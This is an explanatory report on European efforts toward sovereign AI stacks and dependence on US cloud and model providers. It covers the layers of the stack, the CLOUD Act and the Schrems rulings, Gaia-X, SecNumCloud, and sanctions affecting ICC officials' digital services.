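# Sovereign AI stacks: European enterprises, regulators and dependence on US closed-model providers

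## What a sovereign AI stack is, layer by layer

A sovereign AI stack is a set of chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications that its user can keep running without the consent of a foreign company or government. Engineers use "stack" for everything a system needs to work. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines it as the hardware and software that make up an AI system from top to bottom. "Sovereign" is a looser, political word. Governments apply it to whole countries, companies to their own server rooms, and sellers to cloud services that a US firm owns and operates.

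In Europe, AI sovereignty is mainly a question of dependence on the United States. European companies and public bodies get most of their strongest AI models from US developers, and usually access them through US-run data centres using chips designed by Nvidia, also a US company. For years European officials worried mainly that US authorities might read their data, but by 2026 they also worried that Washington might cut off their access to these services.

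### From the chip to the screen

The bottom layer is the chip. Large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that carry out many simple calculations at once. Nvidia designs most of the powerful ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. A bank that has a GPU on site can generally keep using it whatever the US government decides, but it may not be able to buy another. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University survey (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), reports that US export controls on Nvidia's chips delayed Kazakhstan's purchase of its first supercomputer.

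Chips sit in data centres, buildings with enough electricity, cooling and network capacity to run them. Few users own a data centre. Most rent computing over the network from a cloud provider and can adjust how much they rent. *Cloud and AI development act* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) follows the EU's cybersecurity agency in distinguishing three kinds of cloud service. A customer who rents infrastructure gets a virtual computer and installs the operating system on it. A customer who rents a platform also gets the tools for building and running programs, and one who rents an application, such as online office software, gets the finished program. The more the provider supplies, the less work the customer has and the less of the system it controls. The very large providers, in Europe mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

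The model is the layer above the cloud. It is a file of weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model answers. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, keeps control of the file, and customers send in text and get text back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for others to download under a licence, as Meta has done with Llama. Open weights alone do not make a model fully open source, because the developer may still keep the training data and code private.

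Inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers, takes far less computing power than training. The Parliament's researchers note that small language models can run on ordinary computers and large ones on a powerful server. So an organisation that cannot train a large model can still self-host one, which means running it on machines the organisation controls, whether owned or rented.

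Two layers of software complete the stack. Serving software loads the weights into memory, queues users' requests and returns the answers. The application is what people see, such as a chat window or a button in the patient-records system. These parts can be separated quite easily. Data4Life, a health-data organisation, helped build a chatbot for researchers and clinicians at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York. It runs open-weight models with Ollama, a free serving program, and Open WebUI, a free chat window, on the hospital's infrastructure in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Mount Sinai can swap one model for another without asking anybody, but replacing Microsoft would be harder.

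Lock-in occurs when changing supplier is so expensive or laborious that the customer stays. It can arise at any layer of the stack. Meinhardt and colleagues point out, for example, that a customer who moves from Nvidia's chips to AMD's or Intel's has to rewrite a lot of code.

A weakness in a lower layer of the stack also makes control of the higher layers less useful. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which is formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access, from operational sovereignty, which is the practical ability to see what the systems are doing and act on it. If the only people who can repair a data centre's software work in Seattle, a government can have legal sovereignty over that data centre on its own soil but very little operational sovereignty.

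Nobody in Europe has the whole stack, and probably nobody will soon. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) use a longer list of layers, which also includes minerals, energy, networks, data and skilled people, and conclude that almost no country could hold all of it. Their conclusion calls for some caution because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the report with a Brussels institute that has several of the same donors. But EU officials, who have good reason to want a different answer, reached much the same conclusion when they bought cloud services for the EU's own institutions. In the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, they grade services from 0 to 4 and acknowledge that the top grade, full European control with no critical foreign dependency, is out of reach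 today because of chips and other hardware.

### Four powers over the user

If complete independence is not an option, it helps to distinguish four things a supplier, or the government behind it, can do to a user: stop the service, read the data, change the model, and change the price or terms.

The power to stop a service is the bluntest form of control. A developer can close an account, a cloud company can switch off a machine, and a government can order either of them to do it. In June 2026, nine days after the Commission presented its plans for technological sovereignty, a leading US model suddenly became unavailable. Mondaq observes that this made the case for those plans better than any policy paper could have. A cutoff can also take effect slowly. At grade 2 of the Commission's scale, the minimum for its own purchase, a cloud service would keep running after a break with the foreign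 owner of the technology, but it would get no more updates or security patches and would become steadily less safe to use.

Whoever operates the machine on which text is in readable form can read it, and so can any government that can compel that operator. Suppliers often respond to this worry by offering data residency, a promise to keep the data in a given country or region. This keeps files out of reach of authorities who can only seize servers on their own territory, and it helps customers comply with rules on sending personal data abroad. But some laws apply to the company, wherever it stores the data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, US authorities can demand data from a US provider even when the server is in Frankfurt. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to go to court to fight orders to suspend their European services, and to compensate customers for unlawful disclosure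 of their data. Meinhardt and colleagues take these promises as an admission that customers are still exposed, which seems right, because the companies would not need to offer compensation for something that could not happen.

Encryption protects data better than residency does. If the customer alone holds the keys, the provider cannot read the stored files. But a language model has to work on readable text, so encryption protects stored files better than it protects the question a doctor is typing. Confidential computing, in which the processor shields data even while working on it, is meant to close that gap. None of these measures affects the other three powers. The Commission made a similar point when it proposed its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), saying that the EU has an agreement with Washington on data transfers but that sovereignty also concerns "operational autonomy", the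 ability to keep working.

The power to change the model is peculiar to AI, or at least matters much more there than in ordinary software. The developer of a closed model can retrain it, make it refuse requests it used to accept, or replace it with a newer model. A customer who has spent months checking how the model summarises discharge letters then has a different product and must check again. The customer cannot inspect the model to see what has changed, and can keep the old version only if the developer agrees.

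The power over price and terms is ordinary commercial power, and lock-in makes it dangerous even when no government is hostile. For example, OpenAI itself decided to shelve Stargate UK, its plan for a large British data-centre project. Meinhardt and colleagues describe this as a sharp blow to Britain's plans for sovereign AI.

### A hospital's text assistant, run three ways

Suppose that a European hospital wants an assistant to draft letters, translate and summarise records.

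The easiest way (a) is to send the text over the internet to a US closed model. The hospital needs no special hardware and gets the newest models as they appear. The developer and its cloud company hold all four powers, and the US government can act through either. Choosing a European storage region changes little about this.

In arrangement (b) the same model runs in a local sovereign cloud, a service that comes with promises about location, staff, ownership or protection from foreign law. How much the hospital gains depends on which kind it buys, and Meinhardt and colleagues identify three kinds. In the mildest, the hyperscaler still owns and runs everything but adds technical controls, such as keys that the customer holds. In a stronger version, a local company runs the hyperscaler's technology. S3NS, majority-owned by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's, and Bleu, a French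 joint venture, runs Microsoft's. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud falls between these two kinds because EU residents operate it but Amazon owns it. The strictest kind has no connection to the hyperscaler's global network, and sometimes none to the internet. Its buyers are mostly armed forces, intelligence agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

If a local operator runs the stack and the developer agrees to place its closed model there, the power to read data lies mainly with the local company, which is a real improvement. The developer still decides what the model is and keeps a weaker power to stop the service. After a cut-off, the operator could probably keep the machines running for a while, but without patches and possibly without any right to use the model.

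*Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, 2026) describes a real example of arrangement (c), an open-weight model on the hospital's own servers. The university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany, opened the assistant to its staff in March 2025. It runs a version of Meta's Llama with about 90 billion weights on one server with a single Nvidia H100 GPU, and produces about 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Two months after the launch, 322 of the 1,484 employees it was meant for had registered. Of the 91 who completed a survey, 60% were extremely or moderately satisfied with the quality of the answers, and 44% thought they saved at least half an hour a week. But 34 respondents complained about quality, and a common complaint was false answers, such as invented references.

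The survey covers only people who had signed up and chose to reply, and it does not compare the system with a closed model. It is therefore decent evidence that a hospital can run such a system and that staff will use it, but it does not show whether they would prefer GPT. The hospital's independence is also limited, since the chip and the model are both American. Meta cannot switch off or alter the copy in Magdeburg, but that copy will not improve until somebody publishes a better model and the hospital installs it.

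| Power | (a) US closed model over the internet | (b) Same model in a cloud with a local operator | (c) Open-weight model on the hospital's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the service | Developer and cloud company; the US government through either | Local operator; more slowly, the developer, the owner of the cloud technology and the US government, by ending licences and updates | The hospital. Foreign suppliers and governments can withhold new chips and new models |
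| Read the data | Developer and cloud company; US authorities by legal order | Local operator and its own authorities; US authorities if the operator has owners or staff within their reach | The hospital, and any contractor it lets in |
| Change the model | Developer | Developer, though the operator may control the timing | The hospital |
| Change price or terms | Developer and cloud company | Developer, owner of the cloud technology and local operator | Mostly nobody for the copy in use, which stays under its licence; suppliers of hardware, power and support for the rest |

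Column (c) requires the hospital to provide machines and staff and, often, to accept weaker models. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which of the four powers the hospital fears most. A hospital that worries only about confidentiality might do well enough with (b).

### What people mean by sovereignty

Whether any of these arrangements count as sovereign depends on the definition, and European institutions have produced several since late 2025. Some are based on who owns the technology, some on who controls it, and some on whether the user is free to choose it and to leave it.

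Ownership is the strictest test. The *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) lists among its criteria the use of a provider whose top holding company is headquartered in an EU country or, under certain conditions, in a trusted partner country. Arrangement (a) and Amazon's European cloud both fail this test. The Magdeburg hospital does better because it is its own provider, though a purist would object to the chip.

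The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, leans towards control. *Open but Not Powerless* (2025) defines EU digital sovereignty as the capacity for "strategic independence in the digital domain" while staying open and connected to the rest of the world. Its four dimensions are people's rights and skills, markets, infrastructure and data, and governance. On infrastructure, it states that Europe must not only own the equipment but also be able to store, process and govern data according to its own values. This is sensible but hard to apply. A hospital manager, for example, could not use it to choose between (b) and (c). A later brief for the Centre by Manzoni, Farrell and colleagues (2026) gives the term a different meaning, treating digital sovereignty in government as a capacity to contribute to the public good.

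In the *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025), all the member states describe sovereignty as the ability to act autonomously and "to freely choose their own solutions", and call self-sufficiency neither realistic nor desirable. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), by researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, similarly describes it as the capacity to choose one's dependencies and, if necessary, rearrange them. On this view even arrangement (a) could be fairly sovereign, provided that the hospital had a tested substitute and could move to it within days. Malaysia applies the idea extensively. Huynh's *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (2026) describes how Malaysia hosts data centres of both Amazon and the Chinese company Alibaba, which preserves an exit from either but exposes the country to the laws of both companies' home countries.

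The US government also has its own version of sovereignty, which is convenient for US exporters. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told governments in February 2026 that sovereignty meant infrastructure, data, models and policies "within your borders, under your control". According to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, Kratsios thought they could have this immediately by buying the best of the American stack while their own companies caught up. That might work for the power to read, but it is much less persuasive for the power to stop, because the buyer would still need American updates and replacement chips.

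Other writers ask who within a country should control the technology. The economist Rikap (2025) defines digital sovereignty as democratic control of essential technologies by states and their people. By that definition, replacing a US monopolist with a European one would achieve little.

France and Germany also disagree with the European Commission about how to add up the layers. The two countries let strength in one dimension make up for weakness in another, depending on the context. In the Commission's grading for its own cloud purchase, a service's overall grade is its lowest on any of eight objectives, which range from ownership and law to supply chains and security. A provider that has excellent European staff and European owners but does poorly on foreign law would rate well under the Franco-German method and badly under the Commission's.

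The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act defines "frontier AI" and "control" but not sovereignty, although Szczepanski (2026), in *72 mentions of "sovereignty," zero definitions*, counted the word or its adjective 72 times in 129 pages. The Commission relies on graded criteria that a cloud service must meet, and it would keep the power to update them. These criteria are probably more workable than another definition, but they move the argument over ownership, control and exit into the technical annexes.

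## 2013 to 2024: Court rulings, the CLOUD Act and the first European cloud projects

Europeans began arguing about foreign control of their computing well before language models became a concern, and the argument started with personal data. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance programmes. Under one programme, PRISM, the NSA collected messages from US internet companies, including Microsoft, Google and Facebook. Millions of Europeans used these companies' services, and US law gave foreigners abroad little protection from such collection.

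### The two Schrems rulings

Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the Irish data-protection authority because Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending users' data to servers in the United States. EU law generally lets personal data go to a non-EU country only if that country protects it adequately. In 2000 the European Commission had decided that the US met this standard for companies that joined Safe Harbour, a voluntary set of privacy principles. The Irish authority rejected the complaint largely because of that decision.

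In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Commission's Safe Harbour decision. According to the court's press release, *The Court of Justice declares that the Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision is invalid* (2015), the Commission should have established that US law gave people protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, but it had examined only the scheme. Safe Harbour bound the companies that joined it, but not US authorities. When its principles conflicted with US national security or law enforcement, the companies had to disregard the principles.

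The judges did not need to decide whether US protection was in fact equivalent, but they went on to say that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. They added that a law giving people no legal way to see, correct or erase their data compromises the essence of the right to judicial protection. The Court relied on two Commission papers for evidence of what US authorities could do. The Commission had published both in 2013 and then kept Safe Harbour in place for another two years.

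Brussels and Washington then negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, which the Commission approved in 2016. Schrems reformulated his complaint, and in July 2020 the Court struck down Privacy Shield too. According to *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020), the rules for some surveillance programmes set no limits on the authorities' powers and contained no guarantees for foreigners who might become targets. Those foreigners also had no rights they could enforce against US authorities in court. The US had added an ombudsperson to handle complaints, but the Court found no guarantee that the ombudsperson was independent or could bind the intelligence services.

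For most companies, the more important part of the 2020 judgment was its ruling on standard contractual clauses, terms drafted by the Commission under which a recipient abroad promises to protect the data it receives. The Court upheld the clauses, but because a contract cannot bind a government that has not signed it, the European exporter had to check before sending any data whether the other country's law would let the recipient keep its promise. In principle, a furniture maker with a US payroll service now had to assess American surveillance law. If the law would not let the recipient keep its promise, and nothing else could protect the data, the exporter had to stop sending it. If the exporter carried on, the regulator had to step in.

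In 2023 the Commission approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, after President Biden had ordered limits on surveillance and created a review court for complaints from abroad. The framework depends heavily on that order, which a later president could withdraw.

Both rulings concerned data leaving the EU, so keeping data in the EU seemed an obvious answer, and US cloud companies sold storage there. Microsoft went further with its German cloud, which opened in 2016. T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, controlled access to customers' data as a trustee, an arrangement that resembled today's sovereign clouds with local operators. The German cloud cost more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud and lacked some of its functions, and Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it in 2018.

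### What the CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand

Storing data in Europe protected it less than many customers had assumed. In a drugs investigation, US prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. In 2016 a US appeals court ruled for Microsoft, finding that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 did not apply to data stored abroad. The government appealed to the Supreme Court, but before the Court ruled, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, in March 2018. Its central provision, in the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever that data is stored.

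The US government maintains that the CLOUD Act changed very little. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) points out that many other US courts disagreed with the 2016 decision, and that the Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires its more than 60 parties to give themselves the same power over companies on their territory. It lists France, Ireland and Spain among the countries that claim this power. This is a fair answer to the charge that the US law is uniquely aggressive, but a French order reaches far fewer foreigners' files than an American one because the largest cloud companies are American.

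**Who can receive an order.** The CLOUD Act covers companies that let users send and receive messages, and companies that offer the public computer storage or processing. The US Justice Department mentions email, telephone, social media and cloud storage companies. A service that runs a language model on its own machines for paying customers seems to fit the second description, though the Department was writing before such services were common.

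The provider must also be within the jurisdiction of US courts, but it need not be American. *Application of the CLOUD Act to EU Entities*, advice by Ramos, Maciejewski and Jongen (2022) to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that US courts can have jurisdiction over a European company with a US office, and sometimes over one that merely does enough business in the US. Judges consider factors such as whether the company advertises or sells to Americans and whether it uses US servers. A company with no US presence would typically be subject to US jurisdiction only if its activities there were nearly continuous.

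US investigators normally get a warrant for the content of messages and files, which requires a judge to find probable cause to believe that the account contains evidence of a specific crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, they need only a subpoena for names, addresses, connection times and payment details, and some subpoenas need no judge. The same text still lets them demand some content, such as messages more than 180 days old, with a subpoena or a less demanding court order if they notify the customer first.

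Two EU bodies noticed this gap between the American emphasis on warrants and the full text of the law: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *Initial legal assessment of the impact of the US CLOUD Act* (2019) nevertheless accepts that the Act permits only targeted requests in particular investigations, not bulk collection.

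The surveillance programmes at issue in the 2020 ruling rest on intelligence law, chiefly section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets the NSA compel US providers to help it target foreigners abroad without an individual warrant for each. People often confuse the surveillance that Snowden disclosed with the CLOUD Act, but repealing the CLOUD Act would leave the NSA's power in place.

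Storing data on a server in Frankfurt does not by itself keep it out of reach of US courts, because the test is control. If a company's engineer in Seattle can retrieve a file, the company controls it, and a US court can order the company to produce it. The case is harder when a European subsidiary holds the data. The Department of Justice calls the parent's control over such data a question of fact. Ramos and colleagues are much stricter. They say that a European provider that wants to be completely out of reach cannot have a US parent, and would be wise not to give US nationals access to the relevant data. They were answering a question about complete safety, so their caution is to be expected. A subsidiary with separate staff and systems might well persuade a US judge that its parent lacks control, but nobody can promise a customer this in advance.

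The CLOUD Act gives a provider 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change a demand for content if the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident and complying would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. A government qualifies only if it has a CLOUD Act agreement in force with the US and gives providers similar rights. Microsoft's *The CLOUD Act* lists agreements with Britain and Australia. The European Commission opened talks in 2019 but has yet to reach an agreement, so a provider protecting a German customer has to rely on comity, the general principle that courts give some weight to other countries' laws and interests. The EU bodies thought it unclear how far that would help.

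The provider may also be breaking EU law if it complies. Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, recognises a foreign order for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty under which the authorities of one country ask those of another for evidence. The EDPB and EDPS told companies that they should generally refuse direct requests and refer the US authorities to the existing treaty. The EDPB has since repeated that position in draft guidelines. Inside Global Tech reports that European courts will not enforce a foreign authority's demand without such an agreement. A US order can therefore require a provider to disclose data that EU law requires it to withhold, and the customer has no say in which it obeys. The customer may not know about the order, since a US judge can forbid the provider to tell anyone. The Department's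 policy is generally to limit such gag orders to a year, and to ask the business customer for the data directly where that is practical.

The CLOUD Act gives investigators no new power to make a provider decrypt data. Ramos and colleagues think that if only the customer has the keys, prosecutors might struggle even to show that the provider has the data they want. Holding the only keys is the best protection available to a European company that keeps its archive in an American cloud.

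Encryption is far less useful for AI than for storage. The 2020 judgment had left exporters to work out which extra safeguards would make a transfer lawful, and the EDPB (2021) wrote recommendations to help them. According to JD Supra's summary of the November 2020 draft, strong encryption could make storage and backup in a US company's cloud acceptable, but no safeguard would be enough if the cloud provider needed the data "in the clear". The regulators were thinking of ordinary data processing, but the same problem arises when a language model runs on a US company's server.

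### How often it happens

The American reply is that orders require legal process and are rare. The Department of Justice explains the process at length but doesn't give the number of orders. Microsoft publishes regular reports with figures for "enterprise" customers, meaning companies, governments and schools that buy more than 50 user accounts. Each report gives the number of police requests worldwide about these customers, and the number of non-US customers whose content, stored outside the US, went to US law enforcement.

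| Period | Requests about enterprise customers, worldwide | Non-US customers whose content, stored abroad, went to US law enforcement | Of these, in the EU or its close trading partners in EFTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January to June 2024 | 166 | 1 | 0 |
| Microsoft, July to December 2024 | 173 | 5 | 0 |
| Microsoft, January to June 2025 | 168 | 5 | 1 |
| Microsoft, July to December 2025 | 190 | 3 | 1 |

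Two European customers in two years is a very small number, and one of them was a contractor for the US government. The rate Microsoft likes to cite, 0.008% of all the demands it receives, is less informative than it looks, because most of those demands concern private accounts and they come from police forces worldwide. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft disclosed enterprise content to US law enforcement 31 times, and three foreign customers with data abroad is not a trivial share of that.

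More seriously, the figures cover only law enforcement requests. Microsoft reports national security orders separately, so the table omits the kind of access that started the dispute.

In *Number of CLOUD Act requests*, commissioned by the Dutch NCSC, Jongen, Ramos and van Wengen (2022) studied requests to large US providers and thought the results might well hold for other providers. The NCSC titled its summary *'Small chance' of U.S. government accessing European data under CLOUD Act*. Euronews (2025) reported that a later Dutch audit named requests by foreign security services as one of the main risks to digital sovereignty, but also found that US authorities "rarely requested" data under the Act. An unlikely event can still be a main risk if it would do enough damage. The odds are probably acceptable for a town library but not for a defence ministry. The past frequency of requests is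 also a poor guide to what would happen if relations with Washington broke down.

### Gaia-X

One alternative to a legal solution was for Europe to build its own cloud, which France had already tried. In 2012 the French state and large French firms invested in two new cloud companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy. Neither attracted enough customers, and within a few years the telephone companies that had backed them absorbed both.

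Gaia-X was a more ambitious and less direct attempt. Peter Altmaier, then Germany's economy minister, presented it in October 2019, and France joined the following year. It was planned as a federation of existing providers, which would describe their services in a common format and follow common rules on identity, security and moving data. A customer could then store files with one company, rent computing from another, and leave either without rebuilding everything. Many people instead understood Gaia-X as a European rival to Amazon's cloud, and politicians did little to correct this impression. Gaia-X would also support "data spaces", where car makers and their suppliers, for example, could exchange data while each kept control of its own. Services could earn labels, and the strictest label required protection from non-European law.

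Gaia-X was quite a sensible answer to lock-in on paper, but it disappointed almost everyone as a route to independence. Part of the dispute was over the association's decision to admit Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as well as the Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba. These companies could take part in working groups but could not sit on the board. Scaleway, a French cloud provider and founding member, left in 2021 in protest at the project's direction. Defenders replied that a standard for moving between clouds is not much use if the most widely used providers ignore it. That seems right for portability, but it was unlikely to reassure members who had joined to get away from those companies.

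The deeper problem was that Gaia-X produced specifications, while customers wanted services. A common format makes it easier to leave Amazon only if another provider offers a comparable database at a comparable price, and Gaia-X didn't give European providers enough money to build one. Their share of the European cloud market fell from nearly 30% in 2017 to about half that by 2026, according to *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (Meyers, 2026). Gaia-X's ideas did contribute to Catena-X, a data-sharing network for the car industry.

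### SecNumCloud and the dispute over ownership

Meanwhile, the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, was developing SecNumCloud, a qualification for cloud services. It published the requirements in December 2016 and awarded the first qualification in 2019. SecNumCloud was at first mainly a demanding security test, but in 2022 ANSSI added protection against non-European law. Under these rules, the provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% of it individually or 39% together.

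These limits follow fairly directly from the way the CLOUD Act works. The Act reaches data controlled by a company within reach of a US court, so the remedy is to make sure that no such company has control. The rules restrict the origin of the technology much less. A French company can run Google's or Microsoft's software and still qualify, and the ownership of S3NS and Bleu reflects this. SecNumCloud therefore gives strong protection against US access to data but weaker protection against a service being cut off.

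France wanted the same principle in EU law. In 2019 the Commission had asked the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to design a European certification scheme for cloud services, known as EUCS, to replace separate national certificates. The scheme would have several levels of assurance, and France, supported by Italy, Spain and others, pressed for rules on providers' ownership and headquarters at the highest level. The Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden were among the countries that objected.

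Supporters argued that a certificate is misleading if it doesn't account for foreign law, because a service could pass every technical test and still have to hand over its customers' files. Opponents answered that buyers cannot judge how well a company resists hackers from its nationality, and that the rules would shut out some of the best-defended services and invite American retaliation. They also objected to settling a question of trade and foreign policy in a technical scheme. Both sides had a point about security, but this last objection seems the strongest, because only elected governments could decide how much cost and friction with Washington the extra protection was worth.

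A March 2024 draft of the EU's cloud certification scheme dropped the ownership rules and asked providers to disclose where they stored data and which laws applied to them. Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom were among the companies that protested. The scheme had still not been adopted by the end of 2024, and a year later the European Parliament's researchers reported that disagreement between member states was still blocking it. National practices diverged. Italy, for example, allows hyperscalers to serve even the most critical parts of its public administration if they meet conditions on encryption and operations. The question of ownership passed to the Cloud and AI Development Act.

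### From data to models

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within months governments were talking about AI in the same terms they had used for cloud computing. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce meant partly to secure "sovereign capabilities" in large models. France backed AI start-ups as future national champions; the best known, Mistral, was founded that spring. In January 2024 the Commission proposed opening the EU's public supercomputers to companies that wanted to train models.

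The phrase "sovereign AI" owes much of its popularity to Nvidia. In February 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a summit of governments in Dubai that every country needed to own the production of its own intelligence. He argued that a country's data holds its language, history and culture, and that the country should refine this data itself instead of letting others do so and sell it back. Nvidia had a commercial interest in this advice, since countries that follow it have to buy many chips. In May 2024 the company told investors that sovereign AI could bring in close to ten billion dollars that year, compared with nothing the year before. Huang may still be right, but he gave little attention to the buyer's dependence on Nvidia.

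The new term also described a different problem. Europeans could encrypt their own data, move it to Europe or protect it by contract. They could do none of this with GPT-4, because OpenAI kept the weights. A European company could only rent access to the model, find a substitute or hope that someone in Europe would build one.

In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report to the Commission on Europe's competitiveness. He put three US hyperscalers' share of the EU cloud market at 65% and judged that it was too late to build European challengers on the same scale. For sensitive uses, he accepted sovereign clouds built partly on foreign technology, calling them "Europe's second-best available option today" for data security and territorial sovereignty. He recommended an EU law on cloud and AI development and a single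 cloud policy for public administrations and their purchasing.

Draghi's main concern was growth. Europe had too few data centres and expensive energy, and its companies were slow to adopt new technology, so efforts to reduce dependence had to compete for the same money as efforts to make computing cheaper and faster. Later that year Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, gave Henna Virkkunen, whose new post had "tech sovereignty" in its title, the task of drafting the law.

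## 2025: Fear of being cut off, and diverging policies in Washington and Brussels

Virkkunen took office in December 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House seven weeks later. During 2025, European officials who had worried about who could read their data began to ask whether Washington could also switch off their cloud services.

Two early shocks were unrelated to AI. Trump refused to rule out taking Greenland by force from Denmark, a NATO ally. In March the US stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and Ukrainian users also lost access to satellite images that Maxar, a US company, supplied through a US government programme. The US was evidently willing to withhold a digital service to pressure a friendly government.

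### The prosecutor's email

The case European politicians cite most often concerns the email account of Karim Khan, the British lawyer who was chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court, based in The Hague, tries people for war crimes and genocide. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, his former defence minister. Trump responded in February 2025 with sanctions on Khan. Anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison.

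*Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025), an Associated Press report from that May, described the effects. Court staff said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. He could no longer use his bank accounts in Britain, and employees of one human-rights group had stopped answering the court's emails. Microsoft did not reply to the agency's questions.

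In June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told journalists that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* adds that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court during the "disconnecting" of Khan's account. Smith's and the staff's accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested, because the court kept its Microsoft software even though Khan lost his account. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court's own administrators disconnected him.

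A year later the French National Assembly questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon under oath (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, repeated that Microsoft had not cut off the court's services, but added that the matter was outside her responsibilities and offered to send a note. The United States had sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the ICC, in August 2025. When the chair of the inquiry, Philippe Latombe, asked whether this meant that Guillou could not open a Gmail account even as a private person, Google Cloud's head of public affairs confirmed that it did.

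Using a European supplier would not necessarily have helped. In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles*, the inquiry's rapporteur, Chatelain (2026), records Guillou's testimony that two French companies in the insurance business, AXA and MSH International, had stopped reimbursing his medical bills without telling him. He had been treated in Europe, and nobody had paid in dollars. Chatelain calls this over-compliance, meaning that companies with business in the US go further than US law clearly requires because they don't want to test its limits. A European-owned cloud provider with many American customers might well do the same.

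The EU's blocking statute of 1996, which is meant for such cases, forbids European companies to comply with listed foreign sanctions and lets those who suffer damage claim compensation. The Commission can add sanctions to the list, as it did in 2018 when the US restored its measures against Iran. It has not added the ICC sanctions. France, Belgium and Slovenia wanted it to, but Chatelain reports that other governments feared new American tariffs. Opponents also pointed out that companies would have to break either the statute or the American sanctions. French diplomats told the inquiry that a European company could at least cite the ban in its defence before an American court.

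Guillou worried most that judges, members of parliament or Commission officials who enforce EU law against US technology companies would decide differently if they knew they could lose their email and bank cards. He did not expect Washington to disconnect millions of people. In December 2025 the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind much of the EU's digital regulation, from entering the country, along with four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. A visa ban leaves a person's email working, so this was much milder than what happened to Khan and Guillou, but it was aimed at the kind of people Guillou had in mind.

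JusticeInfo describes how much the court's daily work depends on American IT companies, and Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* reports that the court is moving to openDesk, a set of open-source office programs developed for the German public administration.

### What Microsoft told the French Senate

The older worry about data persisted. On 10 June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of legal and public affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. As heise online's *Not sovereign* explains, the senators were asking about data Microsoft receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body used by schools and town halls. They asked Carniaux to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to foreign authorities without the French authorities' agreement. The inquiry's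 summary, the Sénat's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, gives his answer: "Non, je ne peux pas le garantir" ("No, I cannot guarantee it").

Carniaux added that no European company or public body had been affected so far, according to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*. Lagarde said that European customers' data had stayed in the EU since January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. Neither point ruled out US access, because the CLOUD Act applies to data a US provider controls, wherever it is stored. A lawyer could have told the senators this in 2018, but French officials had listened to sales presentations about data residency for years, and now Microsoft itself had conceded the point under oath.

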